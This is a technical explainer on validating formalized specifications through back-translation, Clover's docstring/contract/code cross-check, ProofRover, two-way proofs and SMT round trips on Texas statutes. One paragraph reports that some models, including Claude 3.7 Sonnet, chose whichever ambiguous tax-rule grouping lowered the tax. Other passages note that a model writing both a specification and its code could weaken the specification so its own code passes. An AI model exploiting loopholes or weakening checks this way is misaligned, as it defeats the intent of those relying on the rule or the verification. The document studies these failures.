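Students in the two later student rounds got 23% and 24% of answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and researchers got 15% wrong. When translating English into formulas, both groups of students got 47% wrong and researchers got 28% wrong. Participants did by hand what T2 and T3 do in a round trip. The questions in the two directions were different, and all the students took the same course at one university, so the gap doesn't prove that writing formulas is always harder than reading them. But 15% is a high error rate for experienced people reading single-line formulas.

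Readers had the most trouble with "until". Nine of the eleven students in the last round missed that the second event has to happen. Greenman and colleagues also noticed that somebody could translate `Red until Green` as "Red is on until Green is on" without revealing what they took it to mean, which is partly why they added the questions about runs. Comparing a requirement with its back-translation has the same problem, because if both use "until", the texts match whatever each writer meant. "Green must come on eventually, and Red stays on at least until then" is clumsier, but it can reveal a mismatch with the requirement.

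### When the requirement has two meanings

One of the survey questions included the phrase "Blue will turn on". Greenman and colleagues meant that Blue is on now or later, but many students took it to mean that Blue is off now and comes on later, which is at least as natural a reading. The students had understood the logic, so the fault was in the question. The coders filed 18 answers in the second round under "reasonable variant", and only one more appeared after the researchers reworded the questions.

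The word "positive" can be ambiguous about zero. In English mathematics it excludes zero, but the French "positif" includes it, and people use the word loosely in casual speech. If a requirement asks for "the positive readings", T1 writes `x > 0`, and T2 translates this back as "x is positive", the words match and nobody asks about zero. "x is greater than zero" would at least prompt readers to consider it. A back-translation is generally more useful when it avoids repeating the requirement's own words.

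Laws often combine "and" with "or" without making the grouping clear. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models tax rules with this ambiguity. Suppose a client pays 30% if she lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and otherwise pays 10%. She lives elsewhere, is single and has donated. The rule gives 30% if it is read as (Texas and married) or donated, but 10% if it is read as Texas and (married or donated). Choi and colleagues told the models to keep the tax low, and also tried each rule with the percentages swapped. Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to choose whichever grouping gave the lower tax. A model that has to write both a specification and a program that meets it may have a similar reason to prefer the reading that is easier to meet.

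Ambiguity of this kind is common. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Its program uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive possible readings of a sentence, and accepts a formula if it is equivalent to any of them. This avoids rejecting a formula just because it differs from a single reference answer, but it can also accept readings that hardly anyone intends, such as "no A is P" for "some A is not P".

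Another approach is to formalize a requirement several times and look for differences. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) identifies a requirement as ambiguous when a solver can prove that its formalizations are not equivalent. However, some differences are only in vocabulary. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) formalizes "Every student passed some exam" in three correct ways, using a relation between a student and an exam, a single property that covers both, or grades.

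If the candidate formulas share a vocabulary, their disagreement can be written as a formula. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) calls this formula the ambiguity residue, and it is true in exactly the situations where the candidates disagree. For the two server formulas, it would be "every request has a server, but no one server handles them all". The author only has to say whether that situation is acceptable.

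### Why omissions are hard to notice

Suppose the requirement is "sort the list in increasing order". If the back-translation is "the output is in decreasing order", a reader will notice the conflict whichever text she starts from. If it is "the output is in increasing order", it omits the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input. The requirement supports everything in this back-translation, so she finds the omission only by looking for each part of the requirement in the back-translation. Asking her whether the two texts agree doesn't prompt her to do that, and she may supply the missing condition herself because she knows that sorting keeps the items.

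Testing a formula on examples has a similar weakness, because a formula that lacks a guarantee still accepts every correct output. Only a wrong output can reveal the missing guarantee, so Lahiri altered the outputs of test cases. One formula in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) accepts −1 as well as the correct answer, 1.

Leaving out a condition has the opposite effect and makes the rule stronger. "Members over 65 travel free" becomes "members travel free", which also covers a member of 30. The two sentences don't contradict each other, so a reader who looks only for conflicts will miss this error too. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* points out that models may leave part of a statement unformalized, so it is worth checking separately whether the back-translation covers everything in the requirement and whether it adds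 anything.

Clark and Katz tested how well automatic checks detect a single edit to a correct formula, such as a deleted condition, a swapped quantifier or an added negation. On short sentences from a standard benchmark, their best direct judge rejected 97.8% of the altered formulas. On 2,000 pairs with longer sentences, each with seven to ten predicates, it rejected only 49.9%, while accepting 98.8% of the correct ones. A formula comparison rejected 22% of the altered formulas for short sentences, along with about 10% of the correct ones. For long sentences, it rejected nearly everything, right or wrong. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and current ones would probably do better. The figures also combine deletions with other edits, so they don't measure how much harder an omission is to catch than a contradiction.

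## How does Clover cross-check docstring, specification and code?

A person or a model comparing a back-translation with the requirement can miss something it leaves out. The three-way cross-check adds comparisons that don't depend on anyone's reading of English. It began with Clover (closed-loop verifiable code generation), which Sun and colleagues at Stanford University and VMware Research introduced in 2023 and published at a symposium on AI verification in 2024. Clover starts from a docstring, a contract and code for the same method, whether people or models wrote them. It checks each of the three pairs in both directions and accepts the method only if all six checks pass.

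### Six checks on one method

Take `Largest` again, the Dafny method that finds the largest number in an array. Its body is a loop:

```
top := numbers[0];
var i := 1;
while i < numbers.Length
  invariant 1 <= i <= numbers.Length
  invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> numbers[k] <= top
  invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && numbers[k] == top
{
  if numbers[i] > top { top := numbers[i]; }
  i := i + 1;
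}
```

The `invariant` lines are conditions that hold before and after every pass through the loop. Dafny needs them because it can't try every possible number of passes. Clover counts them as code, not as part of the contract. The six checks are:

- Code against contract: Dafny proves that the body meets the contract. No language model takes part.
- Contract to code: GPT-4 receives the contract and writes a new body. It produces a similar loop, with the same outputs as the original.
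- Docstring to contract: GPT-4 receives the docstring and writes a new contract, in which the array is not empty, no element exceeds the result, and some element equals it. Dafny proves that this is equivalent to the original contract.
- Contract to docstring: GPT-4 describes the contract as returning the maximum value, which is at least as large as every element and is itself an element. In a separate call, GPT-4 judges that this matches the original docstring.
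- Code to docstring: GPT-4 describes the code, and again judges whether the two docstrings match. The code it receives includes the preconditions as `assert` statements, since a loop doesn't reveal which inputs are legal.
- Docstring to code: GPT-4 writes a body from the docstring, and Clover compares its outputs with those of the original.

GPT-4 gets up to three tries at writing code or a contract, and receives Dafny's error messages after each failure. For docstrings, it writes three, and the check passes if any one of them matches. Sun and colleagues also replaced the methods' names with uninformative ones such as `foo`, because GPT-4 could sometimes write the correct code from an incomplete docstring or contract, and a name like `maxArray` largely reveals what the method should do.

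Clover's contract-to-docstring check compares two pieces of prose, so it has the usual weaknesses of prose comparison. The docstring-to-contract check formalizes the requirement a second time and compares the two formulas, with no back-translation. The comparison therefore includes the requirement itself, unlike in a loop that starts from the formula.

### How Clover decides that two versions match

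For contracts, Clover writes the equivalence as a lemma, a statement for Dafny to prove. One lemma covers the preconditions, and another covers the postconditions:

```
lemma SamePostconditions(numbers: array<int>, top: int)
  requires OldPre(numbers) && NewPre(numbers)
  ensures OldPost(numbers, top) <==> NewPost(numbers, top)
{ }
```

Suppose the original contract for `Largest` lacked its second postcondition, which requires the result to occur in the array. For [3, 8], the original would allow a result of 9 but the new contract would not, so the lemma would be false and the check would fail. Dafny never proves a false lemma, but it sometimes fails to prove a true one. One of the correct programs had a postcondition that a value occurs exactly once in an array. GPT-4 expressed the same condition differently and Dafny couldn't prove the two equivalent, so Clover rejected the program.

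Clover compares two versions of the code by running both on five inputs. For the array maximum, the inputs are [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], [−1, −2, −3, −4, −5], [0, 0, 0], [5, 10] and [99]. Each has its largest number at one end, so a method that returned the larger of the first and last elements would pass all five tests, even though it would return 2 for [1, 7, 2]. Sun and colleagues call the test imprecise but good enough for programs this simple, and suggest stronger methods for harder ones.

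Clover compares two docstrings by asking GPT-4 whether they describe exactly the same behaviour. Sun and colleagues found this the least reliable of the three comparisons. GPT-4 detected contradictions but often missed information that appeared in only one docstring.

### Sixty programs and 240 faulty variants

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on CloverBench, a set of 60 small Dafny programs that they wrote by hand, of the kind found in textbooks. Each program has four faulty variants, all of which still pass the Dafny verifier:

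- C1 changes only the docstring.
- C2 weakens only the contract.
- C3 weakens the docstring and the contract together, so that they still agree with each other.
- C6 changes the contract and the code together, so that they agree with each other but not with the docstring.

The Clover paper leaves out the classes that the verifier would reject anyway. It also leaves out C7, in which the docstring, specification and code all change, although that class includes errors shared by all three.

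With one attempt at each check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs. With ten attempts, where a single success was enough to pass a check, it accepted 52. In both cases it accepted none of the 240 faulty variants. Each class had 60 variants, so the true acceptance rate for a class could still be as high as about 5%.

Correct programs mostly failed the checks because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. It nearly always omitted a `reads` clause on its first try, and it kept using syntax that Dafny had dropped. With newer models, Clover would probably reject fewer correct programs for this reason. Failures also tended to occur in the same programs. If the checks had failed independently, about 59% of the correct programs would have passed all six on one attempt, but 75% did, so Sun and colleagues limit their probability model to a single check.

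The table below shows how many of the 60 programs each check rejected with one attempt and with ten. It omits the Dafny verifier, which rejected none.

| Check | Correct programs | C1: docstring | C2: contract | C3: docstring and contract | C6: contract and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract to code | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 26, 16 | 26, 21 | 33, 27 |
| Docstring to contract | 9, 7 | 57, 54 | 60, 60 | 44, 30 | 60, 60 |
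| Contract to docstring | 0, 0 | 42, 34 | 24, 13 | 24, 4 | 42, 27 |
| Code to docstring | 2, 0 | 57, 54 | 0, 0 | 51, 43 | 43, 40 |
| Docstring to code | 11, 4 | 39, 37 | 11, 4 | 31, 18 | 58, 55 |

(The published summary prints 60% beside two of the counts of 24, for contract to docstring in C2 and C3. The results for individual programs confirm 24 rejections in each class, so the rate is 40%.)

Some of these rejections are false alarms on programs that happen to be faulty. In C2, for instance, the docstring and code are unchanged, so the weakened contract cannot have caused the 11 rejections by the docstring-to-code check. The check rejects the same 11 programs when everything is correct.

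Weakened contracts matter most here because a verifier can't detect them. The docstring-to-contract check rejected all 60, but it also rejected 9 correct programs. The contract-to-docstring check rejected no correct programs, but it accepted 36 of the 60 weakened contracts with one attempt and 47 with ten. The contract-to-code check did little better, probably because GPT-4 often guessed the usual method from an incomplete contract. With ten attempts, 35 of the 60 failed only the docstring-to-contract check. Clover therefore catches this kind of error mostly by formalizing the docstring again and using Dafny to compare the new contract with the original.

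The perfect score on C3 is less impressive than it looks. With ten attempts, 29 of the 60 variants failed only one check. Sixteen of them failed only the code-to-docstring check, which depends on GPT-4 noticing a difference between two English texts. Another 11 failed only the docstring-to-contract check, which they should have passed because the docstring and contract in C3 are supposed to agree. GPT-4 may have turned the weakened docstring into the usual, stronger contract, or failed to write a usable one. With a better translator, Clover would have accepted these 11 variants unless another check then caught them.

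Clover also rejects programs by default, so it can score well on faulty ones without detecting their faults. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with CodeLlama-34b, an open model that could hardly write Dafny, Clover accepted 2 of the 60 correct programs. With a model like that, it would reject nearly all the faulty ones too. With GPT-4, Clover accepted no faulty variants, and this result is informative only because it also accepted most of the correct programs.

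Allowing ten attempts makes both correct and faulty programs more likely to pass. If a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a check on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The effect is largest for the contract-to-docstring check in C3, where rejections fell from 24 to 4. GPT-4 writes three docstrings per attempt, so in ten attempts it has up to thirty chances to produce one the judge will accept.

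### Mistakes that nobody planted

Deliberate changes to a correct program may be easier or harder to detect than real mistakes, so Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write code and a contract from each CloverBench docstring 20 times. GPT-4 produced at least one correct answer for 41 of the 60 programs, and Clover accepted at least one correct answer for 39 of those. About 650 of the 1,200 answers were wrong, and Clover accepted none of them.

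This is better evidence than the planted errors, because the same model wrote the contracts and checked them, so it could have repeated its own mistakes. But Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers the Dafny verifier alone would have rejected, and those answers would not be evidence about the other five checks.

Sun and colleagues also tried Clover on MBPP-DFY-50, a set of 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from a Python benchmark. Seventeen were out of scope. Clover accepted 24 of the remaining 33 and rejected 9, and Sun's team concluded that 6 of the 9 rejections were correct. Four of those six programs had preconditions stricter than their docstrings. For example, one docstring allowed empty arrays, but the precondition ruled them out.

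The other two had postconditions that were partly or wholly empty. One method was meant to report whether one list occurs inside another, and had this postcondition:

```
ensures true <== (exists i :: 0 <= i <= |main| - |sub| && sub == main[i..i + |sub|])
```

The arrow means that the right side implies the left. The contract had `true` where `result` should be, so the condition holds whatever the method returns. The body also mistakenly set the result to false after the search, so the method never reported a match. The other contract was for a method that tests whether n is a perfect square. It required only that, if the method returned false, every square smaller than n be different from n, which is always true. The method could therefore return false for 9 without breaking its contract.

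These were published, human-written programs that a verifier would accept, so Clover was useful for reviewing a dataset even with GPT-4.

### What Clover leaves out

Clover handles one method at a time, without helper functions or predicates. This limit ruled out 15 of the 17 excluded programs. The other two had docstrings that didn't specify a unique output for each input. Clover needs a unique output because it compares outputs directly. If a method may return any position at which a number occurs, two correct versions can return different positions, and Clover would reject one of them.

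All 60 programs were short, and GPT-4 had probably seen similar ones during training. Sun and colleagues also tried 41 correct programs in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and Clover accepted 36 of them with ten attempts. They tested no faulty variants in Verus, so this result shows only that GPT-4 could do the translations in another language. CloverBench has since grown to 62 programs, and Amster and colleagues reuse three of its classes of faulty variants to test back-translation.

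Tools that check documentation against code without a contract can handle much larger programs. *CASCADE* (2026) has a language model write both unit tests and an alternative implementation from a method's documentation, and uses the two together to reduce false alarms. On a dataset of real inconsistencies, 88% of its reports were correct. It also found 13 new inconsistencies in widely used open-source projects, and the maintainers fixed 10 of them. This result is more practical than any on CloverBench, but tests cover only some inputs, and without a contract there is no formal specification to prove the code against.

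### Adding tests to the comparison

Clover only accepts or rejects, whereas ProofRover tries to repair disagreements. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) describes how ProofRover brings a program, its specification and a set of tests into agreement, then translates the specification back into prose for the developer to inspect.

In ProofRover's main example, a language model wrote a method that returns the position of the first odd number in an array, or −1 if there is none. The method's contract required the element at the returned position to be odd, with no exception for −1, so verification failed. ProofRover first looks for facts that the code and the contract both support, such as that every element before the returned position is even. It keeps these fixed, along with Dafny's own safety conditions, and uses a language model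 to change the facts on which the code and contract disagree. In the example, the repaired contract required an odd element only if the result was a valid position.

The code and the contract now agreed, but a method that always returned −1 would have met the same contract. Weakening a contract is often the easiest way to resolve a disagreement, and replacing it with `ensures true` would resolve any disagreement. Tests can prevent this. One test calls the method on [2, 3, 4] and asserts that the result is at least 0. Dafny verifies a call using the called method's contract, not its body, so the test fails if the contract is too weak to guarantee the expected answer. If a developer marks a test as trusted, the code and the contract have to change to fit it.

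Mirchev and colleagues began with 60 generated programs that failed verification. ProofRover made code and contract agree for 22 to 31 of them, depending on the model and its settings, while simply asking for the errors to be repaired worked for 11 to 14. They measured each contract's strength by Lahiri's method, as the share of altered test outputs it rejected. Repairing code and contract without tests raised this score only from 0.48 to 0.51. In a second set, code and contract already agreed with each other but not with the tests, and using the tests in the repair raised the score from 0.27 to 0.88. ProofRover repaired only about 30% of that set, and simpler prompts did nearly as well.

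Part of the jump to 0.88 may be automatic. If a contract has to guarantee that the answer for one test is −1, it will reject every altered answer for that test. A fair measure would use inputs that were not used in the repair. But the comparison still shows that agreement between code and contract is no evidence that the contract is strong.

Mirchev and colleagues evaluated the new descriptions by having language models write programs from them. These programs passed verification more often than programs written from the original descriptions, so the new descriptions were detailed enough to program from. The researchers did not test with developers whether the descriptions matched what the developers had wanted.

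### Proofs in both directions

Clover tests whether a contract is complete by having GPT-4 write code from it. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, replace this step with a proof. They give the example of a method `Max` that returns the larger of two integers, but whose only postcondition is `max >= a`. The code meets this contract, so the first direction succeeds. For the second, they generate another method, which works like this:

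```
method TestMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var allowed: int := *;
  assume allowed >= a;
  var returned := Max(a, b);
  assert returned == allowed;
}
```

The first two lines choose an arbitrary value that meets the contract. The last two call `Max` and assert that it returns the same value. Since Dafny uses only the contract of `Max` to verify the call, the assertion holds only if the contract allows exactly one result. For the inputs 3 and 5, the contract allows 3, 4, 5 and anything larger, so the proof fails because the contract is too weak. If both directions succeed, the contract describes the code's behaviour exactly.

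This test uses no language model and covers every input instead of five. Like Clover, though, it penalizes contracts that deliberately leave a choice open. It also depends on Dafny finding the proof.

Only 61% of CloverBench's hand-written contracts passed. Zeng and colleagues present this as a sign of serious quality problems, but the test itself may have caused some of the failures. One of their examples, from MBPP-DFY-50, is a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array. They call its contract ambiguous because it doesn't require the array's length to stay the same, and they add the postcondition `a.Length == old(a).Length`. But the length of a Dafny array can't change, and `old(a)` refers to the same array as `a`, so the new clause was already true. The original contract was complete, and Clover correctly accepted it. The proof represents the modified array as a new one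 that could have any length, which is probably why it needed the clause.

In another case, the newer test seems to have corrected the older one. Clover had rejected task 733 in the same dataset, which Sun and colleagues counted as a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues found the postconditions too weak and strengthened them. Of the 27 programs that Sun and colleagues had judged correct, only this one and the array swap appear on the newer list of faults.

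A two-way proof compares the contract only with the code, not with the requirement. In one generated problem, the task is to count the ways to arrange n players in a tournament bracket. A model wrote code that returns 2^(n − 1) and a contract that requires that value. The proof succeeds in both directions, but the formula counts the possible sets of match results, not the arrangements of players. GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching code and contracts on the new problems, at 2.65%, and many of these matches were simplified programs that didn't solve the stated problem.

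Zeng and colleagues therefore add back-translation as a second step. They prompt a model to imagine the least code that would satisfy the contract, then describe a problem that the code would solve. This is a good way to expose omissions. One requirement was to check whether a visitor's path through a museum used connected rooms and passed certain checkpoints in order. The contract required only that the answer be one of four strings, such as "VALID". The model, Grok-4, described a method that approves every path, which clearly differs from the requirement. When given a stronger contract that lacked only the condition on connected rooms, it wrote that the method ignores the connections. A second model, Claude 4, scored how well this description matched the requirement at 30 out of 100 and named the missing condition.

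However, the published evidence for the judge is uneven. Claude 4 reasonably gave the tournament contract 5 out of 100, but the printed explanation is about ski resorts and mountain revenues. It seems to belong to a different problem, so the example doesn't show that the judge understood the tournament contract.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) also studies the case where one model writes both the specification and the code. In experiments on 400 problems, it scores separately how much of the requirement the specification covers and whether the verifier accepts the code. Without the coverage score, a model could improve its results by writing specifications that are easier to satisfy.

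## Can a solver tell whether meaning survived the round trip?

Clover uses Dafny to compare a contract with a second one that a model wrote from the docstring. A formula comparison ends with a similar check, but its second formula comes through a back-translation (steps T1, T2 and T3). How much the solver's answer reveals about the requirement depends on how the translators tend to fail, which only experiments can show.

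### A dropped exception

Suppose a traffic rule requires drivers to stop at a red light unless they are driving an emergency vehicle. T1 formalizes this correctly. T2 describes the formula as "a driver must stop at a red light", which omits the exception, and T3 formalizes that sentence accurately. Here are the two formulas in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, where the operator comes first and `=>` means "implies":

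```
(declare-const red Bool)
(declare-const emergency Bool)
(declare-const must_stop Bool)
(define-fun original  () Bool (=> (and red (not emergency)) must_stop))
(define-fun roundtrip () Bool (=> red must_stop))
(assert (not (= original roundtrip)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The `assert` line asks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. The solver finds one and (slightly tidied) prints:

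```
sat
red = true, emergency = true, must_stop = false
```

In this situation an emergency vehicle is at a red light and doesn't have to stop. The first formula allows that and the second forbids it. This is the only one of the eight possible combinations of values on which the formulas disagree. If they agreed on all eight, they would be equivalent and the solver would print `unsat`, for "unsatisfiable". The solver's output is easy to misread because `unsat` is the result you want.

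The counterexample identifies the lost exception but doesn't show which step lost it. Here T2 dropped it, so the result is a false alarm about the specification. If T1 had dropped the exception instead, the solver would probably have printed `unsat`.

The comparison also requires both formulas to use the same symbols. If T3 had written `ambulance` instead of `emergency`, the solver would have treated the two as unrelated and reported a difference, whatever the sentence meant. Amrollahi and colleagues, who ran this loop on Texas statutes, therefore included in every prompt a fixed schema of the types and predicates for that area of law. They drafted it by hand from a few pilot rules, had a model extend it, and edited the result. One of their principles was to keep numbers out of predicate names. A solver can derive `speed > 30` from `speed > 35`, but it can't derive `over_30` from `over_35`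 because it treats them as unrelated predicates.

With a shared schema, the back-translations tended to repeat the predicate names word for word, so T3 could often copy a name instead of interpreting the English. That makes agreement easier to reach and less informative. Karia and colleagues, who start their loop from generated formulas, at least use scripts to check that the prose doesn't contain pieces of the formula.

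With three true-or-false variables, the solver could try every case. First-order logic also has quantifiers over domains of any size, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of first-order formulas. In practice, solvers run with a time limit, and some comparisons end without an answer. This has been a minor problem so far. Only 0.66% of the results in Karia's experiments timed out. The statute queries took under a second each, but seven final checks ended in "unknown" or an error. Amrollahi and colleagues counted those as failures.

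### Starting from a random formula

A loop that starts from a formula never runs out of test material, because a grammar can generate as many formulas as you like at any length. Karia and colleagues generated about 85,000 in five sets:

| Set | Largest items | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic, in a rigid form called 3-CNF | 59 operators | 10,000 |
| Propositional logic, free form | 40 operators | 20,000 |
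| First-order logic with made-up names | 37 operators | 19,000 |
| First-order logic with English verbs and people's names | 37 operators | 19,000 |
| Regular expressions (patterns that match strings) | Syntax tree 40 levels deep | 20,000 |

The English names make the prose more natural, if not more sensible. One formula became "Richard experiences a boom, and Yolonda engages in exercise".

Researchers ran 17 language models through the round trip. Each model did both translations, with no memory of the first when it did the second. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew. Outside the 3-CNF set, which the researchers had used to tune their prompts, no model preserved the meaning of more than half of the logical formulas with over 20 operators. Models often put parentheses in the wrong place or misread which operator binds more tightly. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, also failed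 to preserve the meaning of some formulas in a smaller set of about 400.

Suppose every operator carries the same independent risk of an error. A 50% success rate at 20 operators then means a risk of about 3.4% per operator, and a formula with 200 operators would survive the round trip about one time in a thousand. Karia and colleagues note that real specifications often have hundreds of operators. But real specifications also have familiar structure, which random ones lack, and the newest of these models dates from January 2025, so current models would probably keep much longer formulas intact. The decline with length is still a good reason to translate a specification there and back one clause at a time.

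The same experiments support using a solver for the last step. When Karia and colleagues asked the models themselves whether two formulas were equivalent, the answers were reliable only for very short formulas. Word overlap is no more reliable. BLEU, a standard overlap score for machine translation, gives 0.74 out of 1 to two weather reports that differ only in whether it "is raining" or "is not raining" today.

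These tests measure how well a model translates, not whether a particular contract is right, since a model can describe and recover a wrong contract as easily as a right one. The score is still useful for choosing a model to do T2 and T3, particularly if you compute it only over formulas about as long as yours. Karia and colleagues found that scores matched for length correlated at 0.7 or more with results on several other benchmarks of formal translation and reasoning.

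### Starting from a statute

Amrollahi and colleagues start from prose, which is the case that matters to somebody with a requirement. They took 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, and ran the loop once with Claude Opus 4.6 and once with GPT-5.2. When the solver found a difference, they tried to repair it:

1. A model reads the rule x, the formula y, the back-translation x′ and the second formula y′. It compares x with y, then y with x′, then x′ with y′, and names the first step at which the meaning changed.
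2. It explains the mismatch, mentioning only the two texts on either side of that step.
3. A model rewrites the output of the faulty step using the explanation, and the later steps run again.
4. The solver compares the formulas again. The loop stops when they are equivalent or after three repairs.

They call this scoped repair and compared it with two cruder methods, repairing a step chosen at random and rerunning the whole loop from the rule. The figures are the percentage of rules whose two formulas were equivalent:

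| Rules | Translation and repair | Diagnosis | Before repair | Random step | Whole loop again | Diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | Claude | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic | GPT | GPT | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Traffic | GPT | Claude | 61.3 | – | – | 90.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude | Claude | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife | GPT | GPT | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 |
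| Wildlife | GPT | Claude | 67.1 | – | – | 94.7 |

When Claude performed every step, scoped repair gave the highest rates and used the fewest model calls. On traffic rules it took 7.2 calls per repair, compared with 19.9 for rerunning the loop. Two further runs of each experiment gave similar counts, except that on wildlife rules, scoped repair with Claude no longer did better than rerunning the loop.

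The jump from 44.7% to 85.3% doesn't show that the specifications improved by as much, because a repair to T2 or T3 leaves the specification, y, unchanged. On traffic rules, Claude blamed T1 in 25% of its diagnoses, T2 in 21% and T3 in 55%, so about three-quarters of the repairs changed only the texts used for checking. Repairing T3 is right if it really was at fault, since the alarm was then false. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the repair may bring y′ into line with a faulty y and turn a true alarm into a pass. One of the researchers marked the first faulty step in 11 failing rules from the Claude runs without seeing Claude's answers, and agreed with Claude on 7.

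GPT-5.2 did the opposite, attributing the failure to T1 in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. Each T1 diagnosis requires rewriting y and rerunning every later step, so scoped repair effectively reran the loop. On wildlife rules, it used 26.4 calls per repair, more than twice as many as starting again.

The prompt was largely the cause, because it had the model examine T1 first and stop at the first fault. When Amrollahi and colleagues rewrote it to consider all three steps together, T1's share of GPT's first diagnoses fell from 84% to 9% on traffic rules and from 96% to 16% on wildlife rules. They didn't test whether the new diagnoses were more accurate, but a change that large suggests GPT's answer depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the formulas. Claude had handled the original prompt adequately, and using Claude for diagnosis and GPT for the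 other tasks produced the two highest rates in the table.

For 26 rules, at least one of the models failed to reach equivalence by any of the three methods. Four kinds of difficulty recurred (the examples here are invented):

- **A gap in the vocabulary.** If a rule mentions a trailer and the schema has no predicate for one, T1 and T3 may each choose a different substitute.
- **Compound conditions.** T1 and T3 group "and" and "or" differently, as people do with tax rules.
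- **Exceptions that lift a duty.** "A driver who is overtaking need not keep right" may come back as "a driver who is overtaking keeps left", which T3 then formalizes as a duty to keep left.
- **Thresholds that depend on something else.** A limit of 30 by day and 20 by night loses its condition and becomes a single number.

More attempts would not have helped much with these. The loop also handles each rule separately, but statutes often put a definition or an exception in a different section.

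### What a failed check is worth

Amrollahi and colleagues examined in two ways whether rules that failed the solver's check had worse formalizations. First, they had an NLI model compare each rule with its back-translation, and counted the rule as drifting if the NLI model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. After scoped repair, with each model diagnosing its own output, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among failing rules as among passing ones. Over the four runs together, 23 of 75 failing rules (31%) drifted, compared with 57 of 378 passing rules (15%).

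This evidence is weaker than it looks. The NLI model sorted the pairs into six categories, and the researchers defined drift by the two that best separated failing rules from passing ones, so some gap between the groups was guaranteed. (One of the other categories, for back-translations stricter than the rule, was more common among passing rules.) NLI models are also unreliable on legal prose. And because the model compares x with x′, a clumsy back-translation can make a rule drift and fail the solver's check even when y is perfect. Drift and solver failure could therefore rise together for reasons unrelated to the specification.

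In the second test, one of the researchers, who has training in formal methods, read 25 rules alongside their formalizations without seeing the solver's verdicts.

| Solver's verdict | Faithful | One detail wrong | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (14 rules) | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Not equivalent (11 rules) | 8 | 3 | 0 |

This result is small, but it is the most important in the study. Eight of the 11 alarms were false, so someone who reviewed only the failing rules would have spent most of the time reading correct formulas. The difference between the groups is in the right direction, but a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in five even if the verdict were unrelated to faithfulness. Because none of the 25 formalizations was seriously wrong, the sample cannot show whether the loop catches serious errors.

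Applying these rates to all 227 rules after Claude's repairs, when 194 passed and 33 failed, gives a rough estimate that about 14 of the passing formalizations and 9 of the failing ones have a detail wrong. The loop would flag around 40% of the imperfect formalizations and 12% of the faithful ones. Errors would be nearly four times as common among the failures, which is useful for deciding what to read first, but most of the errors would be among the passes. These estimates rest on four imperfect formulas and one reader, so a second study could easily change them substantially. They suggest that a failure is a reason to check the formalization and that a pass is only modest evidence that it is faithful.

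### When the prover only has to accept the formula

Some round-trip studies don't compare the result with the original. In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) had five models formalize 100 competition problems in four proof assistants at once (Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light), describe the four results in English, and formalize that description again. They counted how many statements each assistant accepted as well formed in each round. Rocq accepted 33% in the first round and 32% in the second, HOL Light 31% and 32%, Lean about 11% both times, and Isabelle 9% and 4%.

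Those figures measure how often the models can write valid Rocq or Lean. They reveal almost nothing about meaning, since either language would accept `1 + 1 = 2` in both rounds whatever the problem was. Wu and colleagues call the measure coarse and give an example of what it misses, a logarithm problem in which x, y and z exceed 1 and w is a positive number. The benchmark's Lean version makes all four natural numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made them real numbers in both rounds, and Lean accepted its version each time.

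The model's version seems to be stronger than the benchmark's, because a theorem about all real numbers above 1 also covers every natural number above 1. Wu and colleagues describe it instead as strictly weaker, with information lost. The model's version is also closer to the English problem, which never mentions whole numbers. A solver comparing y with y′ would have passed this example too, and in this case the pass would have been correct.

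### Proving equivalence in Lean

Lean's logic is too expressive for an SMT solver to handle every comparison, so the usual substitute is to look for a proof that one theorem holds if and only if the other does. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro up to five times to write such a proof using a short list of permitted tactics. Lean's kernel then checks the proof, so a mistake by the model cannot get a false equivalence accepted.

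They use this to compare a model's formalization with a trusted reference, but in a round trip y and y′ could take the same two places. One of their problems concerns a point with negative coordinates that is 6 units from the x-axis, 15 from (8, 3) and √n from the origin. The task is to show that n is 52. Writing `Given x y` for the conditions on the point, the reference and two models' versions are:

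```
Reference:  ∀ (x y : ℝ) (n : ℝ≥0), Given x y → √(x^2 + y^2) = √n → n = 52
Version A:  ∀ (x y : ℝ), Given x y → √(x^2 + y^2) = √52
Version B:  ∀ (n : ℕ), n ≥ 1 → (∃ x y : ℝ, Given x y ∧ √(x^2 + y^2) = √n) → n = 52
```

Version A never mentions n, but Gemini proved it equivalent to the reference. Setting n = x² + y² in the reference gives n = 52, which yields A. In the other direction, A gives √n = √52, so n = 52.

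Gemini found no proof for version B, which differs from the reference in the type of n. The reference covers every non-negative real number, but version B covers only whole numbers from 1 upwards, so it doesn't rule out 52.5. Jana and colleagues attribute the missing proof to the "there exists", but that can't be the reason, because "if some point fits, then n is 52" and "for every point that fits, n is 52" are logically equivalent.

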